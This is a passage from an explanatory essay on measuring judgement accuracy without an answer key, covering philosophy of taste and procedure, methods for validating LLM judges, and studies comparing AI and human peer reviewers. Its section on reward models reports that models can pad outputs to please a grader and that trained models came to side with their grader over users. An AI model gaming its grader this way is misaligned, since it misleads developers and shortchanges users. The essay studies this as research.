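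Fixing the weights would settle that, but the reviewers would still have to agree on the ratings. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed a similar problem with literary critics in *Of the Standard of Taste*. They all praise elegance and simplicity and condemn affectation, because praise and blame are part of what those words mean. "But when critics come to particulars," Hume wrote, "this seeming unanimity vanishes." Reviewers who all want papers to be original can likewise disagree about whether a given paper is.

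A rule based only on things anyone can check, such as the number of references, would avoid this difficulty but could miss everything the institution cares about. Conformity to the rule therefore defines accuracy well only to the extent that the rule is valid, which is a separate judgement.

### An official ruling

Perhaps the correct verdict is whatever an authorised body decides, as long as it follows its own procedure. Iris and Omar would then be right if the committee accepts B and rejects C, and Tess would be right if it does the opposite.

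In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguishes three relationships between a procedure and its result, which help to show when this makes sense. In *perfect procedural justice*, people know what a fair result would be independently of the procedure, and the procedure guarantees that result. For example, if the fair way to share a cake is equally, making the person who cuts it take the last piece gives them good reason to cut equal slices.

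In *imperfect procedural justice*, a correct result exists independently of the procedure, but no procedure is sure to reach it. Rawls's example is a criminal trial. A court should convict people only if they committed the crime, but even a properly conducted trial can convict an innocent person.

In *pure procedural justice*, there is no independently correct result, and any outcome of a fair procedure is fair. For example, if people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of money is fair.

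An official ruling can define accuracy only when, as in a fair bet, there is no correct result apart from the one the procedure produces. Peer review partly resembles a trial, because a proof either has a gap or doesn't, and a committee that misses the gap has made a mistake. Choosing between two sound papers for the last available place may be more like a fair bet. But researchers and their employers treat acceptance at a leading conference as a sign of quality, which winning a bet is not. A fair procedure can give the losing author no grounds for complaint and still not show that the winning paper was better.

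An exam board's definitive mark has the same limit. By accepting that it may be wrong, Rhead and colleagues treat marking as an imperfect procedure, in which the quality of an answer doesn't depend on the mark the board gives it.

The legal scholar John Morss argues, against Rawls, that pure procedural justice better describes what we want even from criminal trials. This seems unlikely to satisfy an innocent person imprisoned after a flawless trial. But his dispute with Rawls shows that people can disagree about which kind of procedure an institution is running, and therefore about whether its rulings can be wrong.

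If rulings define accuracy, two committees that reach opposite decisions about the same paper are both correct, and a reviewer's accuracy is only skill at guessing what the committee will decide. Rawls also insists that a pure procedure must actually take place. Almost any distribution of money could have come from a series of fair bets, so that possibility doesn't make a distribution fair. By the same reasoning, even a very good prediction of a committee's decision does not have the authority of the decision itself.

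### The verdict of ideal judges

Hume wanted a standard that didn't treat everyone's taste as equally good. He proposed the joint verdict of "true" critics, who have good sense, a delicate perception of detail, plenty of practice, wide experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. On this view, the correct verdict on B and C is the one such critics would reach together.

To explain delicacy, Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both think it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When someone empties the cask, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume adds that the two men would have been just as good at tasting if nobody had emptied the cask, although it would have been harder to convince the others.

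Reviewing sometimes produces its own answer key. If Tess gave B a 4 because of a gap in the proof, and Iris and Omar later confirm the gap, they have learned that she notices things they miss. This gives them some reason to take her more seriously about C, where no similar check is available. It isn't a very strong reason, because someone excellent at finding gaps in proofs may be poor at judging which questions matter.

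True critics are hard to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes two common objections. The definition is circular if true critics are those who admire the best works and the best works are those that true critics admire. Hume's list of qualities avoids the circle, but someone then has to decide whether a critic's perception is delicate enough or whether they have made the right comparisons, and those judgements also lack a defined correct answer.

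Hume replies that these are questions of fact, even if people argue about them. His reply is fairly convincing for practice and for some kinds of prejudice, which an institution can investigate, but less so for good sense. The inconsistency of Hodgson's wine judges also suggests that people with the right qualities may be scarce even among professionals.

Even the ideal judges might disagree with each other. Hume accepts that some differences between critics are "blameless". A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, he says. One critic cares most about avoiding faults, while another will forgive many faults for a single brilliant passage. Hume thinks no standard can decide between such preferences, though he considers it an error to condemn every style but one's own.

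This describes Iris and Tess well. True critics would presumably all rank A above D, just as Hume thought no sensible person could consider the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton. They might still disagree about B and C. Some scholars read Hume's critics as perfect beings who never disagree. There would then be a single correct verdict, but no conference could assemble a panel of such critics to find it.

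### Right answers that nobody can prove

Failing to find a standard for B and C doesn't prove that neither is better. In *No Right Answer?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1978) argues that even very controversial legal questions nearly always have right answers. He imagines a law that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and people are deeply divided about whether that makes it sacrilegious. The legislators hardly considered the question and are now equally divided themselves.

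Dworkin argues that there can be a right answer despite this uncertainty, just as there is a right answer to whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, even though we are unsure what it is. A sceptic can reply that the cases differ, because the historians would agree if they knew all the physical facts and everybody's thoughts and actions, but the lawyers might not. This reply depends on what Dworkin calls the "demonstrability thesis", that a claim can't be true if nobody could prove it to every rational person once all such facts were known.

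Dworkin's argument against the thesis uses a game about *David Copperfield*. Players make claims about David on questions Dickens never settled, and a claim counts as true if it gives a better explanation of what Dickens wrote than its opposite does. The players can't prove their claims, but they give reasons, often agree, and can tell a strong opposing argument from a weak one. A sceptic who joined in would probably start to find some arguments better than others. He thinks it would then be odd for the sceptic to insist that no answer was better than any other.

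Some questions in the game would have no answer, such as whether David had type A blood, because nothing in the novel makes that type more likely than any other. But the more detail a novel contains, the rarer such questions become. Dworkin argues that a modern legal system contains so many settled rules and decisions that two opposing answers will hardly ever fit them equally well. If two answers do fit equally well, one may still be better as a matter of political morality.

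This argument is weaker for peer review than for law. Dworkin accepts that ties are more likely in legal systems with few settled rules, and a conference has far fewer rules than a national legal system. Its past decisions would also be poor precedents if a second committee would often have reversed them. Even if Dworkin is right about law, many pairs of papers could have no right order.

Dworkin's opponents don't accept his argument even for law. Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs' *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (2024) defends the view of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that when it's unclear whether a rule applies, judges have to find a reasonable compromise between competing interests, and that there isn't "one uniquely correct answer". For example, a law against parking vehicles on the pavement clearly covers cars but may not settle whether it covers tricycles. The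 article argues that a law that doesn't address a case is different from one that excludes it, and that judges who decide unaddressed cases must balance legal principles against moral ones.

The most important objection for measuring accuracy is that Dworkin's right answers provide no usable test. Leiter (2009), in *Objectivity, Morality, and Adjudication*, sees a "strange predicament" in Dworkin's claims that most hard cases have right answers and that judges must use moral argument to find them. People who disagree about a case will often disagree about the moral argument too. Dworkin expects such disagreement and predicts that lawyers will dispute any example of a case with no right answer.

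Waldron (1992) argues in *The Irrelevance of Moral Objectivity* that the existence of objective moral truths makes no difference to how courts should decide cases. That may go too far, because a reviewer who believes there is a right answer has a reason to keep looking for it and to listen to colleagues who disagree. But the argument holds for scoring, because even if C really is better than B, nobody can calculate how often Tess is right without a record of which papers are better.

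### What still counts as a mistake

A judge can make a mistake even when no single answer is correct. Dworkin gives the example of a crime with a sentence of three to five years. The law lets the judge choose within that range, but a sentence of six years would be a mistake. Similarly, 5 and 7 might both be reasonable scores for paper B while 1 is not. This is the idea behind testing AI judges against sets of acceptable ratings.

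The clearest mistakes are false statements. If Omar rejects paper C because it has no control group, but the paper describes one on page 6, his reason is wrong whether or not the paper should be accepted. Correcting him removes one reason for his score, but the score may not change because he may have other objections.

Judges can also ignore the criteria they have agreed to apply. NeurIPS told its 2014 reviewers to make their scores reflect absolute judgements and not to adjust them to balance high and low scores. A reviewer who had four good papers and marked one down for balance would have broken that instruction, and an author could object without proving that the paper deserved to get in. An author could object in the same way if a reviewer left out a required criterion. However, a reviewer who considers originality but gives it little weight has broken no rule if the conference didn't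 set the weights.

Inconsistency is harder to interpret. If Iris gives the same paper an 8 in June and a 3 in July, having learned nothing new, at least one of those scores is probably indefensible, even if nobody can say which. If she changes a 5 to a 6, both scores may be reasonable. Inconsistent reasons can be more revealing than inconsistent scores. If Iris rejects C for having only one experiment but praises B, which also has only one, she needs to explain why this matters only for C.

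Finally, something irrelevant may influence a verdict. Hume thought that a critic should set aside any friendship or enmity with an author, and most conferences would agree. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviews submitted after the 2014 deadline were shorter, with higher scores and lower confidence. The date of a review has no bearing on a paper's merit, but this finding doesn't prove that lateness itself raised the scores, because late reviewers may have differed from punctual ones in other ways.

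An experiment can reveal mistakes in judgement by changing only a feature that the judges should ignore. If a conference has told reviewers to ignore reputation, and they give the same paper higher scores when it carries a famous author's name, some of them have made a mistake. The experimenters can estimate how much the name matters on average without knowing what score the paper deserves, but they usually can't tell which reviewers would have scored it differently under another name.

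## How can an AI judge be trained and tested without an answer key?

Developers usually test an LLM judge by having several people rate each item, treating the majority verdict as correct, and reporting how often the judge matches it. For example, *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) describes a test in which a model picks the better of two items and is marked right if it agrees with the majority of expert raters. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can recognise an unsound research proposal before anyone spends money on it. They took the labels for 1,099 proposals from reviewers and describe these labels as proxies.

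The people who supply the labels often disagree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* cites agreement rates of 66% and 63% in two well-known collections of human preferences between AI systems' answers. A model could match such labels 70% of the time, more often than people agree with each other, without being any better than a person at judging quality.

### The agreement ceiling

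On Cortes and Lawrence's estimate, reviewers of the same paper share about half of the variation in their corrected scores, so two reviewers have a correlation of about 0.5. Call this share $s$. A model that predicts the average opinion of all reviewers has no judge-specific component, so its correlation with a single reviewer is higher:

$$\rho_{\text{two reviewers}} = s = 0.5, \qquad \rho_{\text{model and reviewer}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s}} = \sqrt{s} \approx 0.71$$

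If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers would prefer the same paper in 67% of random pairs, while the model and a reviewer would prefer the same one in 75%. The model's agreement rate is higher only because its scores don't reflect personal opinions.

The gap between the model and a single reviewer is wider when the standard is the average of several reviewers. With an average of three, a fourth reviewer's scores would correlate with the standard at 0.61, and the model's at 0.87.

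By the same formula, a judge's correlation with a single reviewer cannot exceed 0.71 unless the judge learns that reviewer's personal preferences, so a correlation of 0.6 may be much better than it sounds. If only 37% of the variation is common to the wider pool of reviewers, as the 2014 NeurIPS experiment suggests, the limit falls to 0.61.

A model could match human reviewers by learning the wrong thing. Suppose the half of the variation in scores that reviewers share consists of equal parts quality and fashion, and the two are unrelated. A model that recognised only fashionable topics would have a correlation of $0.25/\sqrt{0.25}$, or 0.5, with each reviewer. Two human reviewers have the same correlation with each other, so the model would be indistinguishable from a competent person by its agreement figures.

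### More than one acceptable rating

Majority labels also assume that each item has only one acceptable rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) examines rating indeterminacy, where the instructions leave room for several acceptable ratings. Raters normally have to choose one option, known as a forced choice, but researchers can instead ask them for a "response set" of every option they consider reasonable.

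Suppose people and two LLM judges label 100 summaries as fluent or not fluent. For 30 of the summaries, either label is reasonable, and people who have to choose one say "not fluent". Judge A would also accept either label for those 30, but says "fluent" when it has to choose. Judge B chooses as people do on those 30, but mislabels 10 of the 70 clear cases. A matches people on 70 summaries and B on 90, so the usual test, which counts matches, would select B even though only B made mistakes.

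More forced choices would not solve this. Guerdan and colleagues proved that, unless the instructions fully determine how to rate such items, infinitely many patterns of response sets are consistent with the same forced choices. Their preferred measure compares response sets instead:

$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \left(a^J_k - a^H_k\right)^2\right]$$

Here $a^H_k$ is the share of people who would accept option $k$ for an item, and $a^J_k$ is the chance that the judge would accept it. The shares can add up to more than 1. If 80% of people would accept "fluent" and 60% would accept "not fluent", while the judge's chances are 90% and 40%, the item contributes 0.1² + 0.2², or 0.05, to the total. A lower total means the judge matches people more closely.

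Guerdan and colleagues ran experiments on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. They used each measure of agreement to select a judge, then tested how well that judge decided which outputs to suppress and estimated how common a property such as toxicity is. Judges selected with the usual forced-choice approach performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In a task about the fluency of summaries, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points further off than the best judge's.

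These results depend partly on simulation. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would also have accepted the option they didn't choose. They tried a range of assumptions based on how the models behaved, so the 31% is a worst case under plausible conditions, and typical losses may be much smaller.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend instructions that settle unclear cases, for example by defining a "maybe" or "tie" option. Where that isn't possible, they recommend response sets. These take more effort to collect, but a sample of 100 items with both kinds of rating worked almost as well as complete information.

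A response set doesn't show why a rater accepted two options. Both may be defensible, or the rater may be unable to tell which is right. For example, a tired rater may accept both "yes" and "no" when asked whether a summary contradicts its source, even though that question usually has a correct answer.

### Replacing one member of a panel

An institution may only want to know whether a model could take one person's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test for justifying such a replacement from a modest number of human-labelled examples. Their test is for cases where the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it to cases where different people label different items, as happens in peer review. The adapted test works as follows:

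1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats.
2. For each item, draw a fixed number of human ratings to make an all-human panel.
3. Make a second version of the panel in which the model's rating replaces one of the human ratings.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare how much the members of the two kinds of panel agree.

The test supports the replacement if agreement in the mixed panels is not meaningfully lower. About 100 items are often enough.

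Preserving agreement is a questionable goal, though. If three reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, replacing one reviewer with a model that predicts the average opinion would raise the panel's average correlation to 0.64. Replacing one with the model that recognises only fashionable topics would leave the average at 0.5, so that model should also pass, given enough data and a small margin for error.

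*AltRA-Test* aims to preserve the signal that human annotators share. This suits an institution that wants the shared opinion better than it suits a conference, where a reviewer who is the only one to find a gap in a proof lowers the panel's agreement. In simulations where the researchers knew whether the model was better or worse than the human annotators, the test made more correct decisions than existing methods. Outside a simulation, there is no known answer to which of two sound papers is better.

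### Reviews that predict other reviews

A score leaves out most of what a review contains. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) introduces GEM, a measure that compares written reviews without treating any of them as correct. Its premise is that an informative review makes it easier to predict what another reviewer wrote about the same paper.

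A language model first summarises both reviews in a standard style, so that similar phrasing doesn't count as agreement. A language model then estimates how probable the human review is, with and without the AI review to look at. The difference is the score:

$$\text{score}(x, y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$$

where $x$ is the AI review and $y$ is the human one. The average over many papers estimates the mutual information between the two sets of reviews, which is how much one reveals about the other.

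Suppose the human reviewer complains that a paper has no control group. If the language model gives that complaint a probability of 2% without the AI review and 8% with it, the complaint adds log₂(4), or 2 bits, to the score. In a second version of GEM, the language model has the paper's abstract in both cases, so repeating the abstract in an AI review adds little to the score.

GEM's main advantage is that it is hard to manipulate. Xu and colleagues added the same sentences to every review, which significantly raised the scores given by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model they used as a judge, but not GEM's scores. GEM's correlation with people's ratings of quality was competitive with GPT-4o's.

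The theory behind GEM is more limited. Xu and colleagues proved that if one reviewer's responses are only a noisier version of another's, the noisier reviewer can't score much higher. The result requires the language model's probabilities to be close to the true ones, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. It also doesn't rank two reviewers who notice different things. If Tess alone finds a gap in a proof, her comment does little to predict what Iris and Omar wrote, while a review that repeated a misconception they shared would predict their reviews very well.

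### Testing a judge for contradictions

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* presents SAGE, a test of AI judges that uses no human ratings. SAGE gives a judge six answers to each of 650 questions. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which makes 15 pairs and 30 verdicts per question. The first measure is the share of pairs for which the two verdicts conflict. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is inconsistent regardless of which answer is best.

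In a preliminary check of three smaller models, reversing the order produced conflicting verdicts in 25% to 76% of cases. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, leading models in 2025, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People did worse, giving conflicting verdicts on 33% of pairs in complex tasks. Making their rankings consistent would have required changing about 6.5 verdicts per question.

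According to the paper, the models are inconsistent because they apply different criteria to different pairs. Having the models write their own criteria for each question reduced conflicting verdicts by 16% and ranking contradictions by 11%.

But a program that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect result on both measures. Among the thirteen models in the study, more consistent judges did tend to be more accurate, with correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9 between SAGE and two benchmarks with recorded answers. But this may be only because capable models are usually good at both. The correlation could disappear if developers started training judges to be consistent.

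SAGE also assumes that every set of answers has a ranking. If two answers can be on a par, as Chang argues, a judge who has to record this as a tie might tie both A and a slightly improved A with B, yet prefer the improved A to the original. SAGE would count this as a contradiction, but Chang would not consider it a mistake.

### Turning judgements into a reward

Developers also use judgements to train models, including models that will act as judges. In a common method, people compare pairs of outputs, and a program learns from their choices to give each output a number called a reward. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects the two:

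$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards. The developers then train another model to produce outputs that earn high rewards.

If 60% of people prefer A to B, the difference in reward that fits their choices is ln(60/40), or 0.41. If 95% prefer A, it is 2.94. When the training labels record only the majority's choice, A wins every time in both cases, so the program is trained to predict A with equal confidence whether the vote was close or nearly unanimous.

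Keeping every vote solves only part of the problem. A difference of 0.41 could mean that each person would choose A six times out of ten, or that 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. In either case, a judge that gives the more probable verdict will choose A every time. If the 40% were reviewers who value bold questions, their view would never affect a verdict.

Developers who take only an LLM judge's most probable score also ignore the probabilities it gives to other scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, consistently worked better. If a judge gives a 40% chance to a 7, 35% to a 3 and 25% to a 4, its most probable score is 7 but its average is 4.85. However, the average reflects the model's uncertainty, which may not match the range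 of opinion among people.

Developers can also build a reward from a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A person or an LLM judge scores an output on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted total. This makes it clearer what they are rewarding, and some criteria are easy to check, such as whether a proposal includes a control group. Somebody still has to choose the weights. A model may also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose, for example by adding a control group that doesn't control for any relevant factor.

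Judges' inconsistency is a particular problem in training, where they often have to choose between similar outputs from one model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports about three times as much inconsistency when one model wrote all six answers as when six models of varying ability did.

Training favours whatever behaviour raises the reward, even if the grader rewards it by mistake. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a model graded by GPT-4o could have raised its scores by padding its reviews. Without an answer key to check the reviews' accuracy, developers may be unable to tell whether higher scores reflect better work or work that merely appeals to the grader.

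A model may also learn to seek a grader's approval in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader. This is good evidence that training can have this effect, but one run of one model can't show how common it is. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a similar impression of GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, which he thinks is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly but often poor at working out what the user wanted.

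### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, a field where it is often impossible to check the value of a piece of work. They used a model to write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

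Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Afterwards, Baig and colleagues found 49% agreement between researchers who had not talked to each other. There was clear agreement only when a researcher expressed "strong" confidence in a judgement, at 68% after discussion. When that researcher had also scored the proposals at least two points apart, agreement was 83%, though this figure is based on very few pairs.

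The benchmark consists of 92 pairs that meet both conditions, including pairs of proposals that answer different questions. Each pair's label is the preference of the one confident researcher, not a majority vote.

To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who supplied the label. These scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time, but the two scores in a comparison could come from different people. For 50 of the pairs, a single other researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%. Both figures apply only to cases that somebody found clear. On the full range of proposals, the researchers could hardly predict each other's preferences.

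Even on the clear cases, 77% is not the ceiling. Suppose every researcher has the same chance $p$ of taking the more popular side of a pair, and they choose independently. Two researchers then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.77, \quad \text{which gives } p \approx 0.87$$

A model that always predicted the side popular among researchers would match about 87% of the labels, ten points more than the researchers themselves.

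None of the 19 models came close, with scores between about 41% and 60%. The best was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would have about a 3% chance of reaching 60%, so if all 19 guessed independently, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one would reach it. Fable 5 probably has some ability, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning. Its score also rose from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored each proposal separately.

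Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang reran the test with three of them in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) that two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

A low score can mean that a model is applying different criteria. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same set-up, it matched only about four of the 18 labels for pairs that answered the same question, which is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite an instruction in the rubric not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the models' scores on those 18 pairs improved by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

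The models had other faults that are harder to excuse. Reversing the order of two proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When Baig and colleagues gave them examples of earlier verdicts, the models often relied only on which techniques particular researchers liked.

The researchers' discussions give a better idea of what the labels measure. Baig and colleagues recorded them and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause:

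| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
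| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear text or unfamiliarity with earlier work, and more careful reading or a literature search could largely resolve these. Nearly a quarter were about predictions that doing the research could test. Another fifth were about priorities and may have had no correct answer. Each label combines the researcher's reading, predictions and priorities, so a model that disagrees with a label could have misread the proposal, made a better forecast than the researcher or given more weight to novelty.

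The labels also reflect quick judgements. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 used little reasoning and had no web search. The commenter doubted that the researchers or Fable 5 could form a considered opinion this way.

Models do much better when experimental results determine who was right. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. This is consistent with the *TASTE* results, because choosing experiments that work is a different task from predicting which proposal a confident researcher will prefer. Carrying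 out the proposals in *TASTE* would show which techniques worked, but people could still disagree about which results were worth having.

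## How do AI systems compare with human reviewers of research?

Checking whether an AI reviewer gives papers the same scores or decisions as human reviewers is the simplest comparison, but it is a weak test for peer review because a second NeurIPS committee rejected about half of the papers that the first one accepted. Two reviewers can also both recommend rejection when one has found a real flaw and the other has misread the method. Recent studies have therefore examined the criticisms in reviews and which reviews people find more useful.

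### Checking one criticism at a time

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, divided reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals into individual criticisms. The reviews came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could open the papers' supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web. The researchers recruited 45 scientists from the papers' subfields, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. Each scientist took about four hours to assess one paper's reviews.

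The scientists rated each criticism in up to three steps:

1. *Correctness.* Does the problem really exist in the paper, and does the reviewer state it clearly? If not, the rating stops here.
2. *Significance.* Would fixing the problem meaningfully improve the paper (2 points), is it a marginal matter such as a typo (1), or would the review be better without it (0)? A criticism that gets 0 goes no further.
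3. *Evidence.* Does the reviewer give enough evidence to support the point?

A criticism passed all three steps only if it was correct, got 2 points for significance and had enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
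| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 did significantly better overall than the top-rated humans, while the differences for the other two models could easily be due to chance. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans did, but the scientists considered the models' correct criticisms more significant.

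A rough calculation shows how much depends on the second step. The share of criticisms that pass is approximately

$$\text{passed} \approx \text{correct} \times \text{significant} \times \text{supported}$$

GPT-5.2's whole lead over the top-rated humans comes from the significance of its criticisms. Its overall figure of 60% is approximately 0.862 × 0.72 × 0.971, which implies that about 72% of its correct criticisms got 2 points for significance. The same calculation gives about 57% for the top-rated humans. If GPT-5.2's share had also been 57%, its overall figure would have been about 47%, slightly below theirs.

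Significance was also the rating on which the scientists agreed least. Two of them independently rated the criticisms of 27 papers and gave the same significance rating 59.9% of the time (kappa 0.31), which is about as far above chance as the agreement between two NeurIPS committees. Whether a change would "meaningfully improve" a paper has no defined correct answer, because it depends on what the reader wants from the paper.

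The scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct, which seems like a question of fact, for 85.8% of criticisms. But they thought most criticisms were correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28. If both scientists rejected criticisms at the same rate, these figures imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Some of the disagreement may be because the same question also covered whether the reviewer had been clear.

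Two of the scientists' comments show how the reasons for an unfavourable rating can differ. One criticism from Claude Opus 4.5 was that a study of future air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models. This was wrong, because the study describes such a correction and gives the equation for it. One criticism from GPT-5.2 was that a particle physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. This was true, but the scientist called it irrelevant because CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps that information internally and doesn't expect authors to share it. Someone who thinks physicists should share more might consider it the best point in the review.

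The most common weakness that the scientists described was ignorance of a field's norms, which came up in 54 of 260 comments. Another 37 comments were about models that flagged something as missing when the paper contained it. The most common strength was statistical and methodological rigour. Scientists were also impressed that the models read the code, which one scientist admitted to rarely doing because it takes too long.

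The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. Kim and colleagues describe this as a stricter bar for the models, but it probably helped them on this measure. If a reviewer makes four important points, 100% of their criticisms pass, but adding four typos to the list lowers that to 50%. The scientists' ratings include 544 full passes for the top-rated human reviewers and 259 for GPT-5.2, counting a criticism twice if two scientists passed it, so an author would have received about twice as many good criticisms from the best human reviewer as from GPT-5.2.

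The scientists' overall opinions were also less favourable to GPT-5.2 than the 60.0% figure. They judged its review to be at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, and the other models' reviews in less than a third. This is still a strong result for GPT-5.2, because most papers had about three human reviewers, and a fourth reviewer of the same standard would be the best of the four only about a quarter of the time.

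### Do AI reviewers notice the same things?

Human reviewers of the same paper mostly made different points. Only 25.8% of one reviewer's criticisms matched one in another's review, meaning that both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. The figure for a single AI reviewer was 27.1%, so adding an AI reviewer produces about as much repetition as adding another human. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched no human criticism, and the scientists considered 82% of those correct.

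The AI reviewers repeated each other's criticisms much more than the human reviewers did. When Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another, 21% of the pairs matched for two AI reviewers and 3% for two humans. Part of this gap arises because human reviewers made 8.8 criticisms on average and AI reviewers made 4.2, and longer lists produce many more pairs that have no reason to match. Allowing for this, each AI criticism had an average of about 0.9 matches in another AI review, and each human criticism had about 0.3 in another human review. This reduces the difference from sevenfold to threefold, which is still large.

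Three AI reviewers together criticised 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers criticised, but made only 46% of the same criticisms. An author whose three human reviewers were replaced by three models would therefore lose about half of the humans' specific advice.

### Which reviews do readers prefer?

AAAI's 2026 conference tested AI reviews on a much larger scale. Its system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. It examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, using tools to run code and search the literature. It then criticised and revised its own draft.

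*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, each about one human or AI review. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). But respondents also agreed more strongly that AI reviews overemphasised minor issues (by 0.38 points) and contained technical errors (by 0.22). This is similar to what the scientists found with the Nature papers, where the models raised valuable points but made more mistakes than the best humans.

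The survey measures people's opinions of the reviews, not how accurate the reviews were. Everyone could see which review came from the AI system, and responding was voluntary. Authors also had a reason to prefer the AI review, because the human reviewers scored their papers and the AI system didn't. Authors supplied about 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, so the overall comparison partly reflects who answered. Committee members preferred the AI reviews less strongly than authors did.

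Authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough, so annoyance at being rejected can't fully explain the ratings. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI with a higher standard of human review. They used reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on researchers' drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. The study used 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts. In one version, it had only the manuscript and the instructions given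 to the human reviewers. In another, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web.

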